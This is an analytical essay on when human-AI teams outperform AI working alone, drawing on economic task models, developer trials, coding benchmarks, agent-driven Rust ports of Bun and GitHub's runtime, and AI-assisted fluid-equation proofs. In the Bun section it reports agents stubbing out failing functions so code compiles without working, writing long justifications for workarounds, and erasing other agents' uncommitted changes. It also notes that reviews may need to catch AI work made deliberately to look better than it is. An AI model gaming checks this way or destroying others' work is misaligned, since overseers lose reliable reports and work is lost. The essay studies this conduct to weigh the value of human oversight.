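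Kwa assumed that coding had taken half of researchers' time, that AI had sped up nothing else, and that a line of new code was worth as much as a line of old code. If σ is 1, researchers still divide their time equally between coding and other work, so they produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, for an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

For other values of σ, researchers shift their time. If coding is u times faster per hour and the overall uplift is U, code output rises by a factor of

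M = u^σ × U^(1−σ).

Setting M to 8 and combining this with the earlier formula gives:

| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

If code can't easily replace other work, researchers have little use for more of it and will spend less time coding as coding gets faster. An eightfold increase in code output then implies an enormous speed-up in coding, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase. Under these assumptions, researchers can't be using code and other work in fixed proportions, because even instant coding would only double the time available for other work, so code output could at most double.

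The assumption that coding took half of researchers' time affects the uplift much more than σ does. With σ at 1, the uplift would be 2 if coding had taken a third of their time, and 1.5 if it had taken a fifth. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the share of time spent coding.

AI also tends to write longer code. In an early METR trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. A factor of 1.8 would lower Kwa's estimate to about 2.1. Kwa replies that Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code when the rise began, so longer code can't explain much of the rise.

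A harder objection is that much of the new code may have little value. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that after allowing for wordiness and low-value code, the real increase might be about 2.5 times, which gives an uplift of only 1.6 by the same square-root rule. The model accounts for extra code being worth less only if researchers divide their time sensibly, and they may instead write more code because it has become more fun or because their managers count it. Kwa still thinks the uplift is probably above 2, with a central estimate of 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

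Even if the estimate is correct, it does not measure the speed-up in AI progress as a whole, which also depends on compute. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that progress scales with researchers' speed to the power 0.55, so an uplift of 2.8 would speed up progress by about 1.8 times. The estimate also does not show how close the crossover is, because Anthropic's figure includes no comparison with AI working alone.

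### Automating the production of ideas

Aghion and colleagues apply the task model to research itself. In their version, the rate at which new ideas appear is

A^φ × F,

where A is the stock of existing ideas, φ measures how much old ideas help people find new ones, and F combines the research tasks using the formula above, with σ below 1.

If AI takes over some research tasks and then no more, researchers can concentrate on the rest, and ideas come faster for a while. But the number of researchers still limits long-run growth as long as φ is below 1. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks every year, growth is permanently higher. At a tenth a year, humans would still do 12% of the tasks after 20 years, with about eight times as many people working on each.

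Automating every research task changes the result much more than automating nearly all of them. Once no research task needs a person, ideas lead to more machines, which produce more ideas. If φ is above zero, output in the model then becomes infinite in a finite time. Real output can't do that, so some other limit must take over. In the model, a single remaining human task is enough to prevent the explosion if σ is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, Aghion and colleagues show that growth can explode with only part of the work automated.

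The last human tasks may be well paid. In one simulation of the wider economy, the share of tasks that people do falls towards zero, but workers still receive about two thirds of all income. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on what machines can't make. A fall in the share of tasks that people do is therefore poor evidence that human work is becoming unimportant.

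The remaining human tasks could also take a very long time to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that learns from data and finds that, even where full automation eventually arrives, the human share of tasks falls as a power of time. For example, if the share is inversely proportional to time and reaches 10% in year 10, it takes another 90 years to reach 1%. If a tenth of the remaining tasks were automated each year instead, the same fall would take about 22 years.

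Compute is a likely candidate for the next limit on AI progress after people. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee did all the work, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Despite 900 times as much thinking, the researchers guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, mainly because experiments would still need time on scarce chips. Five people's guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence for the numbers, but they suggest that once AI thinking is plentiful, another person's thinking helps only if it makes better use of the chips than the AI's own thinking would.

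### When one weak step spoils the product

In the formulas so far, a task contributes by being done more. Quality often matters more than quantity, since one security hole can ruin an otherwise excellent program. The economist Michael Kremer built a model around this in 1993, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *The O-Ring Theory of DevOps* (2015) lists its conditions. Production requires a series of tasks, poor work on any one of them lowers the value of the whole product, and quantity can't replace quality, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace a great one. If qᵢ is the share of the product's maximum value that survives task i, the final value is proportional to

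q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

An invented case shows what this does to the order of automation. A worker has eight hours for four tasks. Two hours on a task gives a quality of 80%, and doubling the time halves the shortfall, so four hours gives 90% and eight hours gives 95%. These are the values of the finished product, as a percentage of the maximum, when a machine does some of the tasks:

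| Machine's quality | No tasks automated | One | Two | Three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 41 | 43 | 40 | 33 | 24 |
| 80% | 41 | 49 | 52 | 49 | 41 |
| 90% | 41 | 55 | 66 | 69 | 66 |
| 96% | 41 | 59 | 75 | 84 | 85 |

The worker should hand over one task to a machine with 70% quality, even though the machine does that task worse than the worker did. A machine with 90% quality does every task better than the worker originally did, but the team still outperforms the machine alone, 69 to 66, because the worker can now spend the whole day on one task. Automating the first task is worthwhile once the machine's quality passes 67%, but the last task should stay with the worker until it passes 95%. Comparing an AI with people who currently divide their attention among many tasks can therefore predict too early a date for AI alone to overtake the team.

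In this example, more time improves the quality of the worker's output but not the machine's. But where a test can pick out the best of an agent's many attempts, quantity does replace quality, and the worker's extra hours compete with extra compute, as they did in chess. The focus mechanism is most likely to protect people in tasks without a reliable test, such as judging what a customer will want next year.

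People may also keep a task that AI could do because, according to *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task can make a worker better at related ones. For example, an engineer might keep writing some code to stay good at judging designs. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks then gains little, and most of the benefit comes when AI can take over the rest.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of handing over

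Even if AI were better than people at every task, however much time people had, economists would usually argue that people could still be useful because of comparative advantage. A less productive partner can still contribute by doing the task where they are least far behind. For example, if an AI and a person can each run experiments or review the results, the person can do whichever of the two they are less far behind in.

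| | Experiments per hour | Reviews per hour | Experiments given up per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Person | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

The AI is 20 times as fast as the person at experiments but only 10 times as fast at reviews, so the person should do the reviews. In an hour, the person completes two reviews, which would have taken the AI six minutes. The AI can use those six minutes to run one more experiment, which would have taken the person two hours.

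The AI may have to explain each experiment, answer questions and deal with the person's comments. If this takes more than six minutes of its time for the two reviews, the gain disappears and the AI produces more alone. A later AI that is ten times as fast at both tasks would need only 36 seconds to do the two reviews itself, so handing them over would have to become ten times quicker too. Some parts of the handover, such as writing the explanation, might speed up that much, but any time the AI spends waiting for the person would not.

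Cheap compute lowers the value of the person's work even when handing over a task adds no overhead. If AI time costs $10 an hour, an hour of the person's work that saves six minutes of AI time is worth $1. A laboratory that can buy more AI time at that price shouldn't pay the person more than $1 an hour, or 50 cents if the price halves. Comparative advantage guarantees that people have a most useful task, but not that anyone will pay a living wage for it. If no more compute is for sale, the person's hour is worth as much as the extra experiment that the saved time allows, which might be thousands of dollars.

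Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that comparative advantage can also fail because of the cost of checking. In their model, AI can do several consecutive steps as a chain, and a person checks only the final result. If a check takes t and the AI completes the steps with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected human time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

because the AI has to start again whenever the chain fails.

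A hypothetical task has three steps, and each check takes an hour. The AI always succeeds at the first and third steps and succeeds at the second 95% of the time. A person can do the second step in 50 minutes, while having the AI do it and checking the result would take an average of 63. But if the person does that step, they must also check the first and third steps separately, for a total of 170 minutes. If the AI does all three steps and the person checks once, the average total is 63 minutes. The AI should therefore do the second step, even though the person is faster at it, because the person's involvement breaks the chain and adds a check.

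The order of a job's steps matters as well as their content. Demirer and colleagues compare two ten-step jobs, each with five easy and five hard steps. Each step takes a person five hours, managing one AI attempt takes one hour, and the AI always succeeds at easy steps but only 10% of the time at hard ones. The job takes 30 hours if easy and hard steps alternate, but 26 if the easy steps come together, because one AI attempt can then cover all five. In data on real occupations, they found that steps done with AI tend to cluster, and that similar steps are more likely to involve AI when the steps next to them do. This evidence is only suggestive, because a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation.

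### Models in which no task stays human

Restrepo, who with Acemoglu had explained how new tasks could keep people employed, has since modelled an economy in which AI can do all of them. In *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is the compute used for that work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that total compute grows without limit.

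He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand (or become infinitely valuable) for output to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy and advancing science are possible bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. His main result is that AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, including scientific research. People may keep doing some supplementary work because they do it too cheaply to be worth replacing.

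In the laboratory example, the person should help with reviewing, but the AI has to do most of it. Having people specialise in some bottlenecks and leave the others to AI fails here, even though comparative advantage seems to suggest it. Suppose every experiment needs one review. The AI alone can complete 6.7 reviewed experiments an hour, or 7.3 if the person does two of the reviews. If the person had to do *all* the reviews, the total would fall to two an hour, and it would stay there even with a hundred AI systems.

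When every kind of work is a bottleneck and AI can do all of it, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + the compute that people's work saves),

where A is the output from one unit of compute. People now add to the total instead of limiting it. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. People would still contribute something, but nobody would notice if they stopped, which explains the title.

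Strictly speaking, the output end point never arrives in this model unless working with people uses some compute, because a person always saves a little. If it does, it can use more compute than they save. A laboratory that found a tiny but real benefit from its human staff might therefore already have reached Restrepo's end state.

Restrepo describes two ways the transition to AGI could happen. If compute is scarce, AI takes over each worker's tasks gradually, beginning with those that need the least compute. If compute is plentiful but better algorithms are still needed, AI can take over a task as soon as someone finds out how to automate it, and wages can fall suddenly. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) also examines this transition.

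Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question the assumptions. Compute may not keep growing so fast, because chips are approaching physical limits. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% between 2015 and 2018, although the parallel chips that AI uses held up longer. Scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth no matter how much AI there is. AI may also be able to do a task long before it is the cheaper option. They cite an estimate that, for jobs computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

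These are mainly reasons to expect a delay. Thompson and colleagues give one reason a task could stay human permanently, which is that people sometimes value work because a human did it, as with sport. Few people would value a faster training algorithm for that reason. Thompson and colleagues also observe that growth could continue without people even if AI can't do everything, as long as it can do enough.

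### What the models assume about checking

In Zeira's and Restrepo's models, a unit of AI work is exactly as good as a unit of human work, and no one has to check whether it is. Restrepo states that his AI systems need no human input or guidance. The O-ring model allows machines to do poor work, but whoever assigns the tasks knows how poor that work is.

Demirer and colleagues do account for the work of checking, but a person reviews the end of every chain, so AI never works alone in their model, however good it becomes. The model also assumes that the AI tries again until it succeeds and that the reviewer always recognises success. In the earlier review formula, such a reviewer corrects every error and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. The radiologists and endoscopy reviewers in the clinical studies performed much worse than that.

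The laboratory example counted an AI's review as equal to a person's, which treats checking as just another task to give to whoever does it more cheaply. That is reasonable if reviews are meant to catch ordinary slips, but it may be badly wrong if they are meant to catch mistakes that the reviewing AI would make too, or work that an AI has deliberately made to look better than it is. If the AI's reviews miss all such faults, 20 of them an hour are worth nothing for this purpose, and six minutes of compute can't replace the person's two. In Restrepo's notation, α is then infinite for this kind of reviewing, and his result no longer applies to it.

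The laboratory's AI can run ten experiments an hour if it does no reviewing, and the person can review two. The laboratory could run only two an hour and have the person check both, or run all ten and have the person check one in five. To choose, it would need to know how often serious faults occur and how much harm they do, and none of these models includes either figure.

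## Software engineering with and without a human

Software is a promising place to compare human-AI teams with AI alone on real technical work, because programmers now give AI agents projects that run for days, and a program's tests at least partly measure whether the result works. But most existing measurements compare human-AI teams with people working unaided.

### Trials of developers with and without AI

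METR ran the best-known trials. In the first, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026.

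In a follow-up that began in August 2025, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no change in time.

METR calls these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours unaided. This removes the largest time savings from the data. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

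A reanalysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this explanation. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can partly predict where AI will help, the tasks they held back would probably have shown larger savings than the ones they submitted.

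Both trials compare a developer who may use AI with one who may not, so they test the team against the human alone and don't test the crossover. Even if AI had cut the time by 90%, the trials wouldn't show whether the developer had added anything to the agent's work. The missing tasks would matter here too, because a job that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2 may also be one where the developer adds little. A trial of the crossover would compare the team with an agent that received only the task description. Nobody would have to work without AI, so developers would lose their main reason for refusing.

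Estimates from company data have the same limit. Epoch AI asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository. By the models' estimates, one contributor's output would have taken more than 24 hours of unaided work on a small but growing share of days.

### A benchmark with all three scores

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) measured how humans and AI performed separately and together. They recruited 45 computer science students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each participant did two programming tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, with an hour for each. Five models also attempted 450 tasks by themselves through Copilot, with automatic retries. A solution counted only if it passed every hidden test, including limits on running time and memory.

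| Who did the tasks | Solutions that passed | Average share of tests passed | Tokens used per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model alone | 0.67% | 19% | 0.5 million |
| Person alone | 18.89% | 34% | None |
| Team | 31.11% | 50% | 2.2 million |

(Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes.)

The team did better than either partner alone, so this is synergy. Claude Sonnet 4 performed best of the models working alone and was also the standard model for the comparison. The others were Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All were available in Copilot in July 2025 and were well behind the models engineers were using a year later.

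The models' near-zero score follows from how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks. They wanted problems that needed collaboration, so they took fairly basic algorithms and surrounded them with vague requirements, diagrams or badly documented old code. They kept a type of task only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most one of 20 versions and each of the other screening models solved at most one of 10. One task is to find the most common values in every run of *k* consecutive transactions and add up their occurrences. This is a standard kind of programming exercise, but the researchers made the description long-winded so that a model would struggle to parse it.

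A benchmark made up of tasks an AI failed can measure how often people correct the AI's failures, which is roughly c in the review formula, but not f, the share of right answers they spoil, because it contains hardly any right answers. Suppose an agent completes 950 of 1,000 tasks alone. A reviewer fixes 15 of the 50 failures and spoils 30 of the successes, so the team completes 935. On a benchmark made from the 50 failures, the agent would score 0% and the team 30%, even though the team does worse on the full set.

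CentaurEval therefore shows that people could often help mid-2025 models solve tasks designed to defeat them, but it does not measure how common such tasks are in ordinary programming. The person was also much stronger than the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams tend to gain in that situation. The AI still contributed ideas, since about half of the participants switched to a fundamentally different approach that it had suggested.

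Extra compute would not have closed the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 passed only 3.11% of the tasks even when it had ten attempts at each and needed just one success. That is a tenth of the team's pass rate, and ten attempts would use about 5 million tokens, more than twice as many as the team used. A better model may succeed, however. Luo and colleagues say the need for a human depends on the model, and they expect agents to become able to do some of the tasks alone. They released the 450 tasks so that others can test newer models. A fair update would also need new human participants, since a person working with a 2026 model should do better than 31% too.

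### What the supervisor did in Bun's port

By 2026 engineers were using agents on far larger jobs. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, consisted of about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The port took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices. Sumner was the only engineer supervising the work, which used up to 64 copies of Claude at once. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

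Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner was using an unreleased Anthropic model, so the company benefits from the story. But the Rust version runs in a real product. Sumner reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had used it since June, and the programmer Willison (2026) found the unreleased Bun version's number in his own copy of Claude Code.

The agents wrote the code, but Sumner intervened throughout:

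| What Sumner did | What we know about its effect |
|---|---|
| Chose a close translation of the whole program at once, checked by its existing tests | It gave the agents a specification and a score, but he tried no other plan |
| Spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then read them over | The agents and their reviewers worked from these rules |
| Tested the process on three files before running it on all 1,448 | Unknown |
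| Banned commands with which agents were disrupting one another's work | The agents could then proceed |
| Told reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed long excuses | The workarounds stopped within hours |
| Checked that the tests were running and not being skipped | He found nothing wrong |
| Decided to merge the new code | This committed the project but did not change the code |

Sumner's two interventions in the middle of the work are the best evidence that he improved the result, because he describes what the agents were doing before each one. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a copy of the code began to run commands that set aside or erased uncommitted changes, including other agents' changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for every part of the program to compile, agents replaced functions that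 had errors with empty ones, so the result would compile but not work. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to treat any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification as wrong.

It is less clear that the job needed a person. The empty functions would probably have failed the tests at a later stage, so the agents would have lost time but might still have finished. Another agent might also have noticed that work was disappearing. Agents already did most of the reviewing. Two separate copies of Claude checked each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and they were told to assume it was wrong. Among other things, they caught plausible-looking code that would have freed the same memory twice.

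Several of Sumner's other contributions, including the plan and the translation rules, came before the translation began, so they count as instructions. The next team can also put his ban on the disruptive commands in its instructions. Like the engineer who knew about the server shutdown, Sumner had an advantage on these points only until he wrote them down. The next supervisor will add something only by noticing a problem nobody has described yet.

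Supervision was cheap compared with the computing. If Sumner's time cost $20,000, he had to prevent only about 12% of the $165,000 from being wasted to cover that cost. In the chess example, the operator cost more, at $90 against $14 for the computing that could replace them. Paying one person to oversee dozens of agents may therefore remain worthwhile long after paying someone to watch a single agent do a $5 task stops making sense.

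### GitHub's port, one component at a time

GitHub used agents to move the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, led the project. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes it as a rewrite that would not have been affordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that it took about three and a half months, $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of Toub's time. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

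GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. The port therefore took more human work than Toub's three weeks.

Sumner replaced all of Bun's Zig code at once, while Toub's team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases during the work, so users could find faults in one component before the team had replaced the rest. Working gradually was a human decision, though a future team could include it in the AI's instructions.

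The reviewers can't have checked everything closely. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests (batches of changes submitted for approval). They average more than 6,000 lines each. At 500 lines an hour, one careful reading of the whole program would take 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, and Jovanović notes that no human read all of it. If the reviewers improved the code, they probably did so by choosing which parts to examine and deciding what the automated tests had to cover. The published totals don't show what the agents would have produced without the reviewers.

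Rewrites also suit agents unusually well. As Engineer's Codex points out, the old program serves as a specification, so an agent can compare its version with one that works. It still tends to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. A new product has no earlier version to compare against, and someone has to decide how it should feel to use and which features it should have. Even if agents could port Bun unsupervised, that wouldn't show they had passed the crossover in programming generally.

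### Do unsteered agents still go off course?

Marmorstein (2026) opens *Software's Centaur Era* with a comic scene set in 2030, when AI has completely replaced knowledge work. The narrator asks an agent to keep making money and considers suggesting a problem that seems important, but decides against it because any human judgement would lower his expected return. Marmorstein argues that software is still far from this point, because agents go off course when nobody steers them.

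The scene demands more of AI than the crossover does, because AI alone could outperform every team and still benefit from being told at the outset which problem to work on. But the claim about steering bears directly on the crossover, and Bun's port supports it. Even with a leading model and a detailed guide, agents were interfering with one another's work within minutes. Sumner corrected them with a few changes to their instructions, so the port also suggests that a little steering can be enough.

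How much that steering is worth depends on how often agents go wrong and how long the mistake would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose a project needs n good days of work, and on any day there is a chance p that the agents go off course in a way that ruins whatever follows. If someone checks every evening, the project loses only that day's work and takes n/(1 − p) days on average. If nobody checks until the end, a single bad day ruins the whole run, and the average is n/(1 − p)ⁿ days. For an 11-day project that uses $15,000 of computing a day, as Bun's did, the results are:

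| Chance of going off course each day | Days with a check only at the end | Days with daily checks | Computing saved by daily checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.1 | 12.2 | $342,000 |
| 5% | 19.3 | 11.6 | $116,000 |
| 1% | 12.3 | 11.1 | $18,000 |

A supervisor who costs $20,000 saves far more than that at the 10% rate but slightly less at 1%, even though the project still finishes sooner with one. Longer projects would need a supervisor for longer, since the risk builds up with each day of work. Real mistakes are rarely this destructive, and agents can repair many of them, so the savings in the table are upper estimates for these rates.

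The table also counts every check as the supervisor's, although an agent could do some of them. If a reviewing agent would catch nine out of ten wrong turns, a 10% daily risk falls to about 1% for the person to deal with, which puts the project in the bottom row of the table. The person adds much more if the mistakes the agent misses are the serious ones.

Evidence from later in 2026 still favours Marmorstein on long projects. In November, Engineer's Codex was still warning that agents miss an old system's hidden behaviour, and it reported that Shopify had used a core team of six engineers for 12 weeks to rebuild its Shop app. OpenAI's records of its own research tasks include many that agents failed to complete unaided. Companies' willingness to pay for supervision is weaker evidence, because a company that has never let agents run unsupervised doesn't know what it would lose by doing so.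 It seems safe to conclude that agents still go off course without guidance, but not that the guidance must always come from a person.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

The Rust version passed all of Bun's tests on every platform before Sumner merged it. The tests make more than a million individual checks, and no one had removed or skipped any. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed.

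Some bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One line in the Zig version added a file to a list as part of checking a condition. The Rust version looked almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from the build shipped to users, so the file was never added. The feature worked in the developers' test builds but broke for some users.

In another regression, an agent had set a storage size to 64 instead of the original 2,048, with a comment saying the value was temporary. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from about 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more. The tests, the reviewing agents and Sumner all missed it before the merge. Nineteen regressions is a small number for a million-line change, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 older bugs, but the port would have received a perfect score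 if judged by its test results alone.

The people who maintain a program must also be able to understand and change it. Sumner kept the Rust code close to the Zig original partly so that his team could still maintain it, and he says anyone who understands the old code will understand the new. The test suite doesn't measure how easily people can understand and change the code, so a person may improve a program without raising its test score.

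In an account from the software company madewithlove, a developer asked Claude to break up a piece of code that handled far too many jobs. The tests passed throughout, but the developer kept finding things to improve, and over about ten rounds of review "the code genuinely got better". The test results don't show any of this human contribution, which the developer judged considerable, though people aren't impartial judges of their own advice. Participants in METR's follow-up also said that their code quality and the amount of documentation they wrote could depend on whether they had used AI, which the time measurements don't capture.

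Agents can easily produce more code than people have time to review and accept. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) doubted that the port was complete. By 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge, Bun had not published an official release of the Rust version. In the previous 18 days, open pull requests from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475, an increase of about 67 a day.

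The missing release is not strong evidence against the code, since Sumner explained in July that he had merged it before he was confident enough to release it. The backlog doesn't measure quality either, because some of the proposals may be excellent and others may be duplicates. But a small team can't read 67 extra proposals a day with much care, let alone clear the ones already waiting. Review can then limit the gains from faster coding, as it did at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

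If the maintainers let agents approve the changes, the backlog would shrink quickly. But they couldn't tell whether that made Bun better or worse without knowing how often their own rejections are right. A maintainer who rejects a change that passes every test may have seen a real flaw, or may be rejecting a good change, which is a false override. Sometimes nobody can tell which until someone has to modify that part of the program months later.

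## Mathematics and science with and without a human

Tests show only whether software works in the cases they cover, which is how Bun's port passed more than a million checks and still contained 19 regressions. Mathematicians can check their work more thoroughly, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable language. But research involves choosing a question worth answering, finding an answer, checking it, and explaining it so that others can use it. In 2026, how much people contributed differed greatly between these four activities.

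### Fluid equations that break down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid with viscosity (internal friction) moves, and the Euler equations describe how a fluid without viscosity moves. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations could "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. For the Euler equations, a flow can also blow up by spinning infinitely fast at a point.

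The problem is easier if a smooth outside force may push the fluid. A mathematician can then design a flow that blows up, calculate how far it departs from the equations, and treat that difference as the force. The hard part is keeping the force smooth while the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Without a force, the flow must satisfy the equations exactly. The prize problem allows a disproof with or without a force.

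Two groups proved blowup in 2026. OpenAI describes its proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The other group was Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Matei Coiculescu joined them for one result.

| Published | Equations | Outside force | Who found the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Euler | Yes | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI |
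| September | Euler | No | Nearly 100 OpenAI agents, in about 50 hours |
| September | Navier–Stokes | Yes | About 10,000 OpenAI agents, in 88 hours |
| November | Euler | No | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, with AI |
| November | Navier–Stokes | No | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI |

The proof in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) starts with a smooth flow and adds a faint, fine ripple near one point. The flow stretches the ripple until it is strong enough to amplify an even finer one, and so on. The stages get shorter, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1. To avoid needing a force, the proof corrects the errors at each stage by specifying where the fluid's particles must end up and working out the starting velocity that takes them there.

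### Choosing the question

On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI's staff set their agents to work on all the open ones. They gave separate groups of agents versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that called for opposite answers. They also assigned some easier problems, including one on the Euler equations. When the agents solved the Euler problem, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to the others.

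Quanta Magazine called the agents autonomous but also said they were under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and both descriptions are fair. The original problem statements count as instructions, but moving agents in response to the Euler result went beyond that, so strictly this was a human-AI team with very little human input. OpenAI has described no run in which the agents chose their own problems, so nobody can say how much the staff's decisions helped. A poor choice would have been expensive, since executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). However, the staff followed a simple rule, putting more effort into the harder problem because an easier version had just been solved, and they could include that rule in the instructions next time.

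The Clay Institute had already identified the prize problem as important. Most researchers have to find their own questions, and physicists report that AI is still poor at this. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on physics calculations, reports that agents asked for new problems concentrate on details that people find uninteresting. It also reports that agents are bad at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier, related one that is still worth solving. OpenAI's staff had done something similar when they added the Euler equations to the list.

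These are impressions, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge, and other researchers may have had different experiences. King agrees with them, listing the ability to identify important questions, not just tractable ones, among the remaining strengths of human scientists. Nobody has tested this by having people and agents choose questions separately and comparing the results, a test that could take years. The case for human judgement is therefore plausible but rests mainly on expert opinion, as it partly does for choosing experiments in AI laboratories.

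### Finding the answer

The November proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, by two mathematicians with an AI system, is stronger than the one by OpenAI's 10,000 agents, which worked nearly alone. It settles what happens without a force, which OpenAI's proof doesn't, and it also answers OpenAI's question because having no force is a special case of having a smooth one. The stronger theorem doesn't establish that the team outperformed the agents, because the Euler results suggest the opposite. OpenAI's agents proved blowup without a force more than two months before Buckmaster and his colleagues published their own proof.

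Neither pair is a controlled comparison. OpenAI used an internal model, while Buckmaster and Alpöge used other systems and finished 11 weeks later, when models had improved and OpenAI's proof was public. The budgets can't be compared either. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would amount to about 100 years of continuous work, and there is no equivalent figure for the other side. Failed attempts also tend to go unpublished. A proper test would run the same model on many problems, each with and without mathematicians, on the same total budget.

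The mathematicians' contribution is also unclear. According to *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026), they said that Anthropic's Claude proved the November result "under their guidance". The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof follows one of the approaches experts expected to work. This approach builds an approximate solution numerically, then proves that an exact one lies nearby. The mathematicians may have contributed a decisive idea, or they may mostly have told Claude which known approach to use.

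Better evidence of a human contribution comes from before the AI work began. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing the method of repeatedly adding finer ripples, and Buckmaster thanks them for laying the foundation of the Euler proof. Tao's *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) also describes the September results as building on their work. Without those ideas, Buckmaster and Alpöge would have had a much harder problem, but the ideas were in published papers, which an agent can read as well as a person can.

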